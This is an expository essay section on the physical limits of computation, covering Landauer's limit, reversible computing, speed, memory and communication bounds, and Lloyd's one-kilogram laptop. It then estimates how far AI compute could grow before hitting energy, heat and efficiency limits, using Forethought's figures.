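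Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), a group in Jerusalem, came closer to a usable memory in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. They used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, at 4.2 K, which can rest in either of two places a few nanometres apart. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the group estimates that such a bit would run at about five times Landauer's limit. They measured the losses while rocking the vortex back and forth, and used simulations to estimate the energy needed for an erasure. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* reports that the lowest work per cycle in one configuration was four times the limit, and also that this was not an erasure.

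One of the journal's three referees opposed publication because the group had inferred the work rather than measured it. The most efficient wells also let the vortex hop by itself thousands of times a second, so they would lose a stored bit in less than a millisecond. The estimate leaves out the energy needed for cooling. With a perfect refrigerator, the total would be five times the limit at room temperature, and real refrigerators use more energy.

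Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* that the limit is the same for a bit stored in a single quantum system as for an ordinary bit. In practice the quantum bit is harder to erase well, because it needs more precise control and more time. An ordinary bit consists of many particles, and the state of the majority effectively determines its value, so weakly cooling them all at once is enough. They add that reaching the limit requires unlimited time, energy or complexity.

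### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics whom Jun and colleagues cite among the sceptics, thinks the usual proofs of Landauer's limit assume what they are supposed to show. He and John Earman put the problem as a dilemma in the late 1990s. If the demon and its memory obey the second law, the demon must fail, and we learn nothing more by talking about information. If we don't know whether they obey it, a proof that relies on the second law, as the third step above does, assumes the very thing in doubt.

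Norton also objects to the first step. A bit with unknown contents is in one well all along, and not knowing which one doesn't give it extra thermodynamic entropy. In his view, the proofs wrongly equate such a bit with a particle that can move between both wells.

Bennett conceded in 2003 that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he defended it as a way of seeing which steps of a computation must dissipate energy. If he is right, critics of the singularity shouldn't count Landauer's limit and the second law as independent evidence, and any exception found to the second law could also remove the limit.

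Another reply avoids the second law altogether. It uses the relation that Aimet and colleagues start from. Let a memory and its surroundings evolve together under quantum mechanics. Suppose that they begin uncorrelated, with the surroundings in thermal equilibrium at temperature T. If the surroundings take up heat Q and the memory's entropy changes by ΔS, then

Q/(kT) + ΔS/k = I + D

I measures the correlation that builds up between the memory and its surroundings, and D measures how far the surroundings end up from their original thermal state. Neither can be negative, and a reset makes ΔS equal to −k ln 2, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. Here the limit depends on the starting conditions. Norton could answer that these conditions already contain the statistical assumption behind the second law. That seems fair, but the conditions are specific enough to check for a given machine.

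This derivation still counts uncertainty about the bit as entropy. The defence is that a reset must work for both starting states, and the basic laws of motion never merge two different histories into one. If the memory no longer shows whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference must remain somewhere in the surroundings. The bead experiments don't settle the matter, because their procedures lower the barrier and let the particle wander, and Norton thinks this step creates the extra entropy.

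In later work, Norton argues that thermal jostling makes every molecular-scale step unreliable unless something drives it forward. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of completing a step would require dissipating about kT ln 20, or 3 kT, of energy, which is more than Landauer's limit. If so, real machines have less room for growth than the limit suggests. However, this energy is dissipated per step, so a step that moved a billion bits together might require it only once.

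### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit depends on the second law of thermodynamics, the measured temperature of the surroundings, and the assumption that the computer erases bits. The last is a design assumption, which an engineer can drop without any new physics.

Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. An AND gate returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nobody can tell which from the output. A Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs, can compute AND without losing information. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores the original bits. Reversible computing builds whole calculations from such steps. As *Kinetic Inductors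 Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) points out, no fundamental law sets a minimum on the heat from a reversible gate.

The intermediate results would eventually fill the memory, and erasing them would release the heat that keeping them had avoided. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid this by running the calculation forwards, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone. Suppose a calculation takes 10^15 gate operations and gives a 1,000-bit answer. Erasing one bit per operation at room temperature would release at least 2.9 × 10^-6 joules of heat. With Bennett's method, only the answer ever needs erasing, which releases at least 2.9 × 10^-18 joules.

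Saving energy this way takes more time and memory. Running the computation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine has to store the intermediate results until it can undo them. Bennett later found ways to undo them in stages, which saves memory but repeats more of the work. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, treats the extra wires, unwanted outputs and undoing steps as overhead to be weighed against the energy saved.

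Reversible machines also have to run slowly. An ordinary chip switches by charging and discharging capacitors abruptly, which turns the switching energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. According to *RENESIS*, the energy lost per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. So a gate that runs ten times slower releases about a tenth of the heat per operation and a hundredth per second. The same cooling system could then handle 100 times as many gates, which together would do ten times as many operations per second. This helps with work that can be done in parallel, if someone can afford 100 times the hardware, but steps that must happen one after another take ten times longer.

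Error correction brings back some erasure. To repair a fault, a machine must turn both the faulty state and the correct state into the correct one, which merges two states. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check, the uncertainty to remove is about 0.00002 bits per stored bit. The minimum heat is then nearly 50,000 times smaller than for erasing the bit, and it rises with the error rate.

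### Reversible hardware by 2026

In 1984, JASON, a group that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic as a way to reduce the energy use of chips, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later funded a test chip. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips from ordinary transistors. About as much power flows into such a chip as into the original design, so any saving depends on the power supply that recycles the energy. A supply that lost 10% of the energy on each cycle would limit the saving to about tenfold, however good the logic was.

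In *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014), Markov reported that reversible superconducting circuits near absolute zero had used less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation. He thought they did not appear to scale to large sizes and were no more practical than the alternatives. In a superconducting shift register, which only passes bits along a line, experimenters have measured less than kT ln 2 per step at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. When they mixed two kinds of circuit in the same register, the energy per step rose to about 16 times kT ln 2.

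This hardware supports Bennett's central claim that a machine can move information using less energy than erasing it would take, but it is far from a reversible general-purpose computer. Markov also noted that wires and the amplifiers along them use 30% to 60% of the energy in conventional chips, and reversible gates alone wouldn't save that energy. Today's best conventional chips still use orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's limit, as Neuser and colleagues note, so designers can improve them a great deal before they need reversibility to get below that limit.

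### Two mistakes in using the limit

People often turn Landauer's limit into a maximum number of calculations per joule by assuming that each arithmetic operation erases one bit. The number of erasures depends on how the machine does the arithmetic. Take the addition of two random 32-bit numbers, with any final carry dropped:

- If the machine keeps the sum and one of the original numbers, it can recover the other by subtraction. It need not erase anything.
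- If it keeps only the sum, 64 bits have become 32, so it must erase 32 bits, which costs at least 9.2 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature.
- If it uses a standard circuit with five gates for each binary digit, and every gate overwrites its previous output, it may erase up to 160 bits, at a cost of up to 4.6 × 10^-19 joules even at the limit.

Landauer's limit sets a minimum amount of heat per erased bit. It does not by itself restrict how fast a machine can run or how many reversible steps it can take. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that even learning can release almost no heat if the learner has a supply of blank memory. Reversible gates that work slowly enough can copy any number of bits about the world into that memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

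Preparing blank memory also takes energy, however. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore apply Landauer's limit to machines that keep reusing a fixed amount of memory. A machine with a terabyte of blank memory could record 8 × 10^12 bits before it had to clear any of them. Clearing them all at room temperature would then take at least 2.3 × 10^-8 joules.

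## Calculating the limits on speed, memory and communication

A computer that never erased a bit would avoid Landauer's limit, but its speed and memory would still be finite. It would need energy to change state, space to store information, and time to send signals between its parts. Each of these requirements sets a limit that can be calculated for one kilogram of matter.

### Speed

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed an early limit on computing speed in 1962. By his estimate, as usually stated, a machine with energy E can process at most E/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, which links the energy of a vibration to its frequency. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could process about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.

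Rolf Landauer distrusted quick arguments of this kind. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) quotes his remark that a formula written on a napkin can persuade people over lunch, but the "trouble begins when people publish their napkins". Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the energy-time uncertainty relation. The relation limits how quickly a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state. It does not mean that measuring energy precisely takes a long time.

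Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved a firmer result. Let E be a system's average energy, counted from the lowest energy the system can have. The shortest time in which it can reach a fully distinguishable state is

t = h/4E

So it can make at most 4E/h such changes a second. Physicists often write this rate as 2E/(πħ), where ħ is h divided by 2π.

A quantum state with one exact energy never measurably changes. A state that combines different energies can change because each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h, so the parts drift out of step. For example, an equal combination of zero energy and energy 2E has an average energy of E. After a time h/4E, its two parts are exactly out of step, and the system is in a state fully distinguishable from the original. Margolus and Levitin proved that no other combination with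 the same average energy reaches a fully distinguishable state sooner. An older bound used the spread of energies instead of the average, so it left open whether a system with little average energy but an enormous spread could change arbitrarily fast.

The Margolus-Levitin bound for a kilogram turned wholly into energy is 5.4 × 10^50 changes of state a second, four times Bremermann's estimate. This rate applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of new states needs twice as long for each change, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 changes a second.

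The energy that limits a computer's speed only has to be present, so a reversible computer could in principle use the same joule again and again. Landauer's limit, by contrast, concerns energy that leaves as heat. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total speed because, as Lloyd points out, a thousand processors that share the energy equally each run at a thousandth of the speed.

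The bound itself rests on a general law, quantum mechanics, and on the measured value of Planck's constant. Applying it to computers adds the design assumptions that all the machine's mass takes part in the computing and that every computing step ends in a distinguishable state. The second assumption turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, justify it on the grounds that nobody can tell other states apart without error.

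### Memory

The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a region by its energy and size. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. In Sandberg's version, this is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram multiplied by each metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram inside it could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

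The number is finite because quantum uncertainty limits how finely a system's possible positions and speeds can be divided into distinguishable states. Jacob Bekenstein reached the formula by thinking about black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, but the hole gains mass and its surface area grows. Physicists assign a black hole an entropy proportional to that area. If total entropy cannot fall, the object cannot have contained more entropy than the hole gained, which limits the number of bits it could have held.

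Black holes are also the objects that reach the bound. A kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Multiplying the mass, the radius and Sandberg's constant gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits, the same number Lloyd calculates from the hole's surface area. That is only about 4.8 petabytes, or the capacity of a few hundred large hard drives. Squeezing a fixed mass therefore reduces the information it can hold. A black hole that filled the litre could hold about 7 × 10^67 bits, but it would weigh seven times as much as the Earth.

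For a kilogram in a litre, Lloyd gets a far lower figure by counting what could actually be in there. The largest number of arrangements comes from turning the matter into hot radiation. Its entropy is

S = (4/3) k (π²rV/30ħ³c³)^(1/4) E^(3/4)

where V is the volume, k is Boltzmann's constant, and r counts the kinds of particle light enough to appear at that temperature, with some weighting. Lloyd counts only photons, for which r is 2, and divides S by k ln 2 to get 2.1 × 10^31 bits. The Bekenstein bound is about 75 billion times higher. Sandberg considers Lloyd's formula much the stronger constraint in practice.

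Undiscovered particles would not change this figure much, because memory grows only as the fourth root of r. A ten-thousandfold increase in r would raise the memory tenfold. Memory also grows as the fourth root of volume, so spreading the kilogram through ten cubic metres instead of a litre would give ten times the memory.

Both figures rest on general laws, but those laws are not equally well tested. Physicists understand hot radiation well, while Bekenstein's argument extends the second law to black holes, whose entropy nobody has measured. The kilogram and the litre are design assumptions, and a computer with more mass and volume can have more memory.

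### Communication

A signal takes at least d/c to travel a distance d. For a kilogram in a litre, about 10 centimetres across, this is a third of a nanosecond. Here is the delay for machines of other sizes, with the number of cycles that a processor running at 3 gigahertz would complete in the meantime:

| Machine | Width | Light delay | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
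| Planet the size of the Earth | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | About 130 million |
| Machine spanning Neptune's orbit | 9 billion km | 8.3 hours | About 90 trillion |

Real signals in wires are slower than light in empty space, so the actual delays are longer.

A large machine can do a lot of work in total despite communication delays. At constant density, a machine with a thousand times as many parts is ten times as wide. It can perform a thousand times as many steps a second, but a message takes ten times as long to cross it. The larger machine is therefore faster at work that splits into independent pieces, but slower at work in which every part must wait for messages from every other part.

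Sandberg applies the limit set by the speed of light to minds. The human brain takes tenths of a second to act as a whole, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A mind that worked at human speed could therefore be about that wide, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays began to slow it. If it thought a million times faster, it would have to fit within about 30 metres.

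He calls a planet-sized computer a "Jupiter brain". One of his designs, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. He estimates that a solid diamond ball much larger than this would crush itself. Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus. Its molecular parts could switch up to about 10^15 times a second before the energy broke their chemical bonds, so each part could take 60 trillion steps while one message crossed the computer. Zeus as a whole could still react about as quickly as a person, though that would be extremely slow compared with its parts.

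Sandberg thinks such a mind would work in layers. Small, fast modules would handle most of the thinking locally, and slower levels above them would intervene only when necessary. In the brain, quick local systems similarly run much of perception and movement before a person becomes aware of it. Layering makes delays matter less but doesn't eliminate them, because a decision that needs information from the whole machine still has to wait for that information to arrive.

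Cooling, by contrast, favors a larger computer. Sandberg calculated the size at which a solar-powered shell around the Sun, cooled only by radiating heat into space, could erase the most bits. The best radius was 629 light-hours, so a message would take 52 days to cross from one side to the other. He called this far too large to be practical.

Signal delay was one reason to expect a minimum time for each round of improvement in Solomonoff's example. Each generation could be smaller than the last to shorten the delay, but the Bekenstein bound would then allow each generation less memory.

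The limit from light delay rests on a general law, relativity, and the measured speed of light. It also assumes a design in which messages cross ordinary space and distant parts have to exchange information.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, combined these limits in a thought experiment. He asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics held it back, and called it the "ultimate laptop". The calculation goes as follows:

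1. Turn the kilogram wholly into energy. This gives 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb.
2. Apply the Margolus-Levitin bound, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.
3. Let the energy fill the litre as radiation. The temperature is then 587 million kelvin, nearly 40 times that at the centre of the Sun.
4. Convert the radiation's entropy into memory, which gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits.
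5. Divide the operations by the bits. Each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second.

Each bit would flip more than eight billion times in the time light takes to cross the laptop, so the laptop would behave like a vast collection of computers working in parallel.

Lloyd never suggested that anyone could build this computer, and compared the contents of its memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang". No known container would hold them, because radiation with that much energy in a litre exerts a pressure of about 3 × 10^19 pascals, some 180 million times the pressure at which Sandberg estimates that diamond collapses. Nobody has a practical way to turn a kilogram of ordinary matter entirely into light, either.

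Errors would also limit the laptop, because correcting them means getting rid of unwanted information, and its surface can radiate only about 7 × 10^40 bits a second. It could therefore tolerate only about one error in every 10 billion operations. Even then, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun, and would need a fresh supply of energy several times per nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that such a machine would have to run below the maximum speed. He also assumed complete control over every particle, whereas engineers keep quantum computers cold and at low energy because control is difficult.

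Another version uses ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored single bits on individual nuclei. Electromagnetic forces within matter allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, which gives 10^40 operations per second in total. Getting information in and out would be slow. Through a single channel carrying 10^12 bits per second, reading just 10^23 bits would take more than 3,000 years.

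Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would leave its computing speed unchanged and eliminate most of the communication delay, since a signal could travel around the hole in about the time it takes one bit to flip. But the hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Lloyd's black-hole computer also works only if the radiation from the hole carries back out the information that went in, and whether it does depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet.

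| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 | Controlling and reading every nucleus |
| Radiation in a litre | 2.1 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | Pressure, heat and control |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | Evaporation, and unknown physics |

In the comparison with real machines, the ordinary-matter row is the more useful one. It needs engineering far beyond today's, but no explosion.

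### Jordan's objection to the speed limit

Margolus and Levitin proved a limit on how fast a quantum system can reach new distinguishable states. Applying this limit to computing speed relies on the doubtful assumption that a computer must reach a new distinguishable state for every operation. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a theoretical machine that can perform any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states.

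The design builds on earlier ones by Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev. Alongside the bits that hold the calculation, the machine has a counter that records how many operations have taken place. Jordan puts the counter into a superposition, a quantum state that combines many values at once, so the machine is at many stages of the calculation together. For a calculation with G operations, the simplest version works like this:

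1. Add G dummy operations, which do nothing, before the real ones, and another G after them.
2. Start the counter in a broad wave spread over the first G values. These all belong to dummy operations, so the machine has not secretly done any of the work in advance.
3. Let the wave travel along the counter, through the real operations and into the final dummies.
4. Measure the result. Every counter value that the wave now covers comes after the last real operation, so the calculation is complete.

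The wave is so broad that it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier. Only its positions at the start, the middle and the end are fully distinct, whether G is a thousand or a trillion. The exact time of each operation is very uncertain, but the operations still happen in the right order. In practice the wave also spreads as it travels, so Jordan gives an example with longer stretches of dummies, in which the calculation has at least an 88% chance of finishing.

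In this design, the number of operations per second for a given energy grows in proportion to G, so energy alone cannot set a maximum, though this does not mean that computers can be infinitely fast. If the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, a longer calculation needs less energy but runs no faster. Getting more speed from the same energy requires stronger forces as G grows. Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, but he leaves open whether another design could avoid this requirement and whether any such machine could withstand noise.

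Jordan suggests that the spacing between bits could set a speed limit instead. An operation on two bits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. Atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in about 7 × 10^-19 seconds. By this reasoning, 10^25 atoms could perform about 10^43 two-bit operations a second, regardless of how much energy they used. This is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, but tens of millions of times smaller than his figure for the laptop. Jordan doubts that this calculation is valid for matter so dense that quantum gravity becomes important, because it may no longer be clear which parts are close together.

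5.4 × 10^50 is a good estimate for a computer that reaches a new distinguishable state with each operation. Critics of the singularity who call it a proven maximum for every possible computer overstate the theorem.

### What quantum computers can and cannot add

A limit on steps per second does not determine how much a machine can achieve, since a better algorithm may need fewer steps. To find one entry in an unsorted list of a trillion, an ordinary computer has to check half a trillion entries on average. Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm needs only about 800,000 steps, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the list's length. But these steps have to run one after another, so extra processors help less than in an ordinary search.

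For some problems, the saving is much larger. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers into primes. Its number of steps grows roughly as a power of the number of digits, far more slowly than in any known method for ordinary computers. Quantum computers are also well suited to simulating other quantum systems, such as molecules. Fully describing the state of 50 quantum bits can require 2^50 numbers, about 10^15, but a quantum computer can represent that state with just 50 quantum bits. The introduction to *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (Lloyd, 2001) credits Lloyd with showing in the 1990s that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate almost any other quantum system.

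Quantum computers don't offer savings this large on most problems. Nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest puzzles whose answers are easy to check, which include many timetabling problems. We would therefore have to test how much quantum computing speeds up AI research, because we can't calculate it from physics alone.

Some writers suggest that quantum computers could solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time and memory. Computer scientists call this ability hypercomputation, and they define it by comparison with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop.

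Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that quantum computers cannot get past this barrier. A quantum bit cannot store infinite information, even though it can be in infinitely many combinations of 0 and 1, because measuring it gives only a 0 or a 1 and a finite region can hold only finite information. More directly, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping track of all the numbers that describe it. A quantum computer therefore cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine could never solve, although the simulation may take an impractical amount of time and memory.

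Grabowska and Gunia are right up to this point. They then argue that quantum computers cannot lead to superintelligence through a technological singularity, because they think a singularity would require crossing Turing's barrier. That doesn't follow. Nobody has shown that people can solve problems that a Turing machine can't, yet people design computers. A machine could be far better at design than any human engineer without crossing the barrier. Grabowska and Gunia make a better point that nobody has shown that general intelligence depends on quantum effects. Quantum computers may therefore be unnecessary for superintelligence, but that is no reason to think superintelligence is impossible.

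### The limits so far

A different design, or more matter and space, could overcome most of these limits without new physics. Where applicable, values are for one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre.

| Limit | Formula | Value | Kind of premise | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin limit on energy use | Heat released on Earth = heat radiated into space | Earth's surface at 373 K | General law, measured quantity, design assumption | Using the energy away from the Earth |
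| Landauer's limit | kT ln 2 per erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J at 300 K | General law, measured temperature, design assumption that the machine erases bits | Reversible computing, or a failure of the second law |
| Bremermann's estimate | E/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second | General law, loosely applied | The Margolus-Levitin bound has replaced it |
| Margolus-Levitin bound | 2E/(πħ) | 5.4 × 10^50 changes per second | General law; as a limit on computing, also a design assumption about steps | For computing, a design with many operations per distinguishable state; for the bound itself, a failure of quantum mechanics |
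| Signal time between neighbouring atoms | Spacing/c | About 10^43 two-bit operations per second | General law, measured spacing, design assumption of ordinary matter | Denser matter, or signals faster than light |
| Bekenstein bound | 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 bits | General law, extended to black holes | A failure of the second law for black holes; more mass or space raises the value |
| Memory of hot radiation | S/(k ln 2) | 2.1 × 10^31 bits | General law, known particles, design assumption of a fixed mass and volume | More mass or space, or an enormous number of new light particles |
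| Memory of ordinary matter | One bit per nucleus | About 10^25 bits | Measured quantity, design assumption | Several bits per nucleus, or another form of matter |
| Light delay | d/c | 0.33 nanoseconds across 10 cm | General law, measured speed, design assumption that distant parts must communicate | Signals faster than light, or a shortcut through space |
| Turing's barrier | None; a mathematical proof | No general test for whether programs stop | Mathematics, plus the assumption that no physical process outdoes a Turing machine | A physical process that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time |

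## Measuring the room left for growth

A physical limit slows growth only when machines get near it. To judge whether limits rule out a technological singularity, we need the room for growth, which is the factor between what machines achieve today and what physics allows. One of the few attempts to estimate it for AI as a whole is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group published that March as a rough note. It measures the room in effective compute:

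| Source of growth | Room in orders of magnitude | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | A comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | About 6 | Landauer's limit, for chips that erase bits |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | About 5 | Sunlight reaching the ground |
| More chips, using the whole output of the Sun | 9 more | The Sun's measured output |

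The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to 32. Forethought left out human constraints such as regulation, and warned that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit did.

The four estimates are not equally reliable. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output very precisely, but nobody has measured how good learning software could become.

### Rebuilding the chip figure

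At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. To convert this into arithmetic operations, Forethought considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. It turns 16 bits into 8, so it must erase at least 8. Forethought allows two more erasures for intermediate results, which gives ten per operation and a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. That left room for efficiency to grow by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 6.

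Chips have improved since then, but this hardly changes the answer. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use for hardware in general, chips would have reached about 2 × 10^13 operations per joule by October 2026, leaving room for 6.2 more orders of magnitude.

The number of erasures matters more. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 320 gates. If every gate overwrites its previous output, one multiplication may erase about 320 bits instead of ten. The maximum then falls to about 10^18 operations per joule, which leaves only 5 orders of magnitude of room. Reversible computing would increase the room. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computers, knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the trade-off between speed and energy loss. He also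 thought the switch to reversible computing might take decades, even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems.

Much of this room is out of reach for today's technology. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current types of chips could become about 200 times more efficient, or just over 2 orders of magnitude. The other 4 orders of magnitude would require devices that nobody yet manufactures.

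### The guess behind the software figure

Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. It guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Software would then have room to become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient.

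The brain is probably not the best possible learner, either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. To allow for this, Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range it takes from work by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The figure of 10^29 came from assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its training probably used fewer than 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the supply of chips could support a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 operations by 2030. If GPT-6 Astra used 10^27, Forethought's method would give 3 orders of magnitude of growth up to the brain's efficiency and about 10 in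 total.

The rest of the estimate would still be very uncertain, because 4 and 10 orders of magnitude differ by a factor of a million. Neither number is based on a law of physics. The software figure is best read as an informed guess about how much more efficient learning could be than it is in the brain. A critic who thinks the brain's learning is already close to the maximum possible efficiency could reasonably cut the figure to 3 or 4.

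### Doublings and dates

Exponential growth can use up even an enormous amount of room within a human lifetime. Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude are about 106 doublings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At a slightly slower rate of one doubling every four months, growth would use up the whole range in about 35 years.

| What grows | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years at one doubling every four months |
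|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 40 | 13 |
| Software and chip design | 18 | 60 | 20 |
| These plus chip production on Earth | 23 | 76 | 25 |
| These plus the whole output of the Sun | 32 | 106 | 35 |

The calculation shows how long the room for growth would last if the pace stayed constant, which is unlikely. At the separate rates Genewein and colleagues use, algorithms would take 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude, and hardware would take about 37 years to improve by 6.5. If energy use grew as fast as investment, by a factor of 2.5 a year, the room for chip production on Earth would last less than 13 years. Growth would then depend on building solar collectors in space. Growth of nine orders of magnitude is about 30 doublings, so it would take about 30 years if factories could double the number of collectors every year.

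Lack of money may limit growth much sooner than physics does. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the growth since ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years. This would delay progress toward the physical limits but not lower them.

Even a large error in the total would change the dates little. If Forethought's total were a million times too high, growth at one doubling every four months would reach the limit less than seven years earlier.

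### Energy supply

People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, so this is an average of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth intercepts about 8,600 times as much power from the Sun, and the Sun's total output is about two billion times what the Earth intercepts.

| Power | Terawatts | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
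|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present energy use | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1,200 | 60 | 190 | 27 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 8,600 | 420 | 60 |
| Waste heat at the Kelvin limit | 440,000 | 22,000 | 470 | 67 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1,430 | 204 |

The slower rate is the average growth of world energy use from 1964 to 2024. The faster one is the preprint's estimate of recent growth in AI electricity use.

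Forethought gets its 5 orders of magnitude on Earth from two increases. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that share could rise a hundredfold. It also expects that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. If this means 3,000 times all present energy use, it equals about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light they receive, so the figure is close to the most anyone could hope to capture.

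### Waste heat

How much waste heat warms the Earth depends on the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which says that a surface radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. When that rate rises by a small percentage, the temperature rises by about a quarter of that percentage.

Suppose that people released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is 60 times present energy use.

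1. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach it, or 121,000 terawatts. One per cent of that is about 1,200 terawatts.
2. To get rid of the extra heat, the Earth must radiate 1% more power.
3. Its absolute temperature must then rise by about 0.25%.
4. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, so the warming is about 0.7°C.

The real warming would be larger, since warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists' usual best estimate is about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square metre. The extra 1% is about 2.4 watts per square metre, so the same sensitivity gives about 1.8°C. Today's waste heat is 0.016% of absorbed sunlight and, by the simple calculation, warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree.

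Heat therefore limits energy use on Earth, and it becomes a serious problem long before the oceans boil. How soon could AI reach that limit?

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* puts the Kelvin limit 67 years away by applying AI's 15% growth rate to all human energy use from the start. But it puts AI's share of electricity in 2024 at only 1.5%, or about 0.05 terawatts. Even that looks too high, because according to Forethought, all data centres together use 1% to 1.5% of electricity, and AI accounts for only 10% to 20% of their use. Starting from 0.05 terawatts at 15% growth, AI alone would take about 67 years to release heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight and about 107 years to reach the Kelvin limit.

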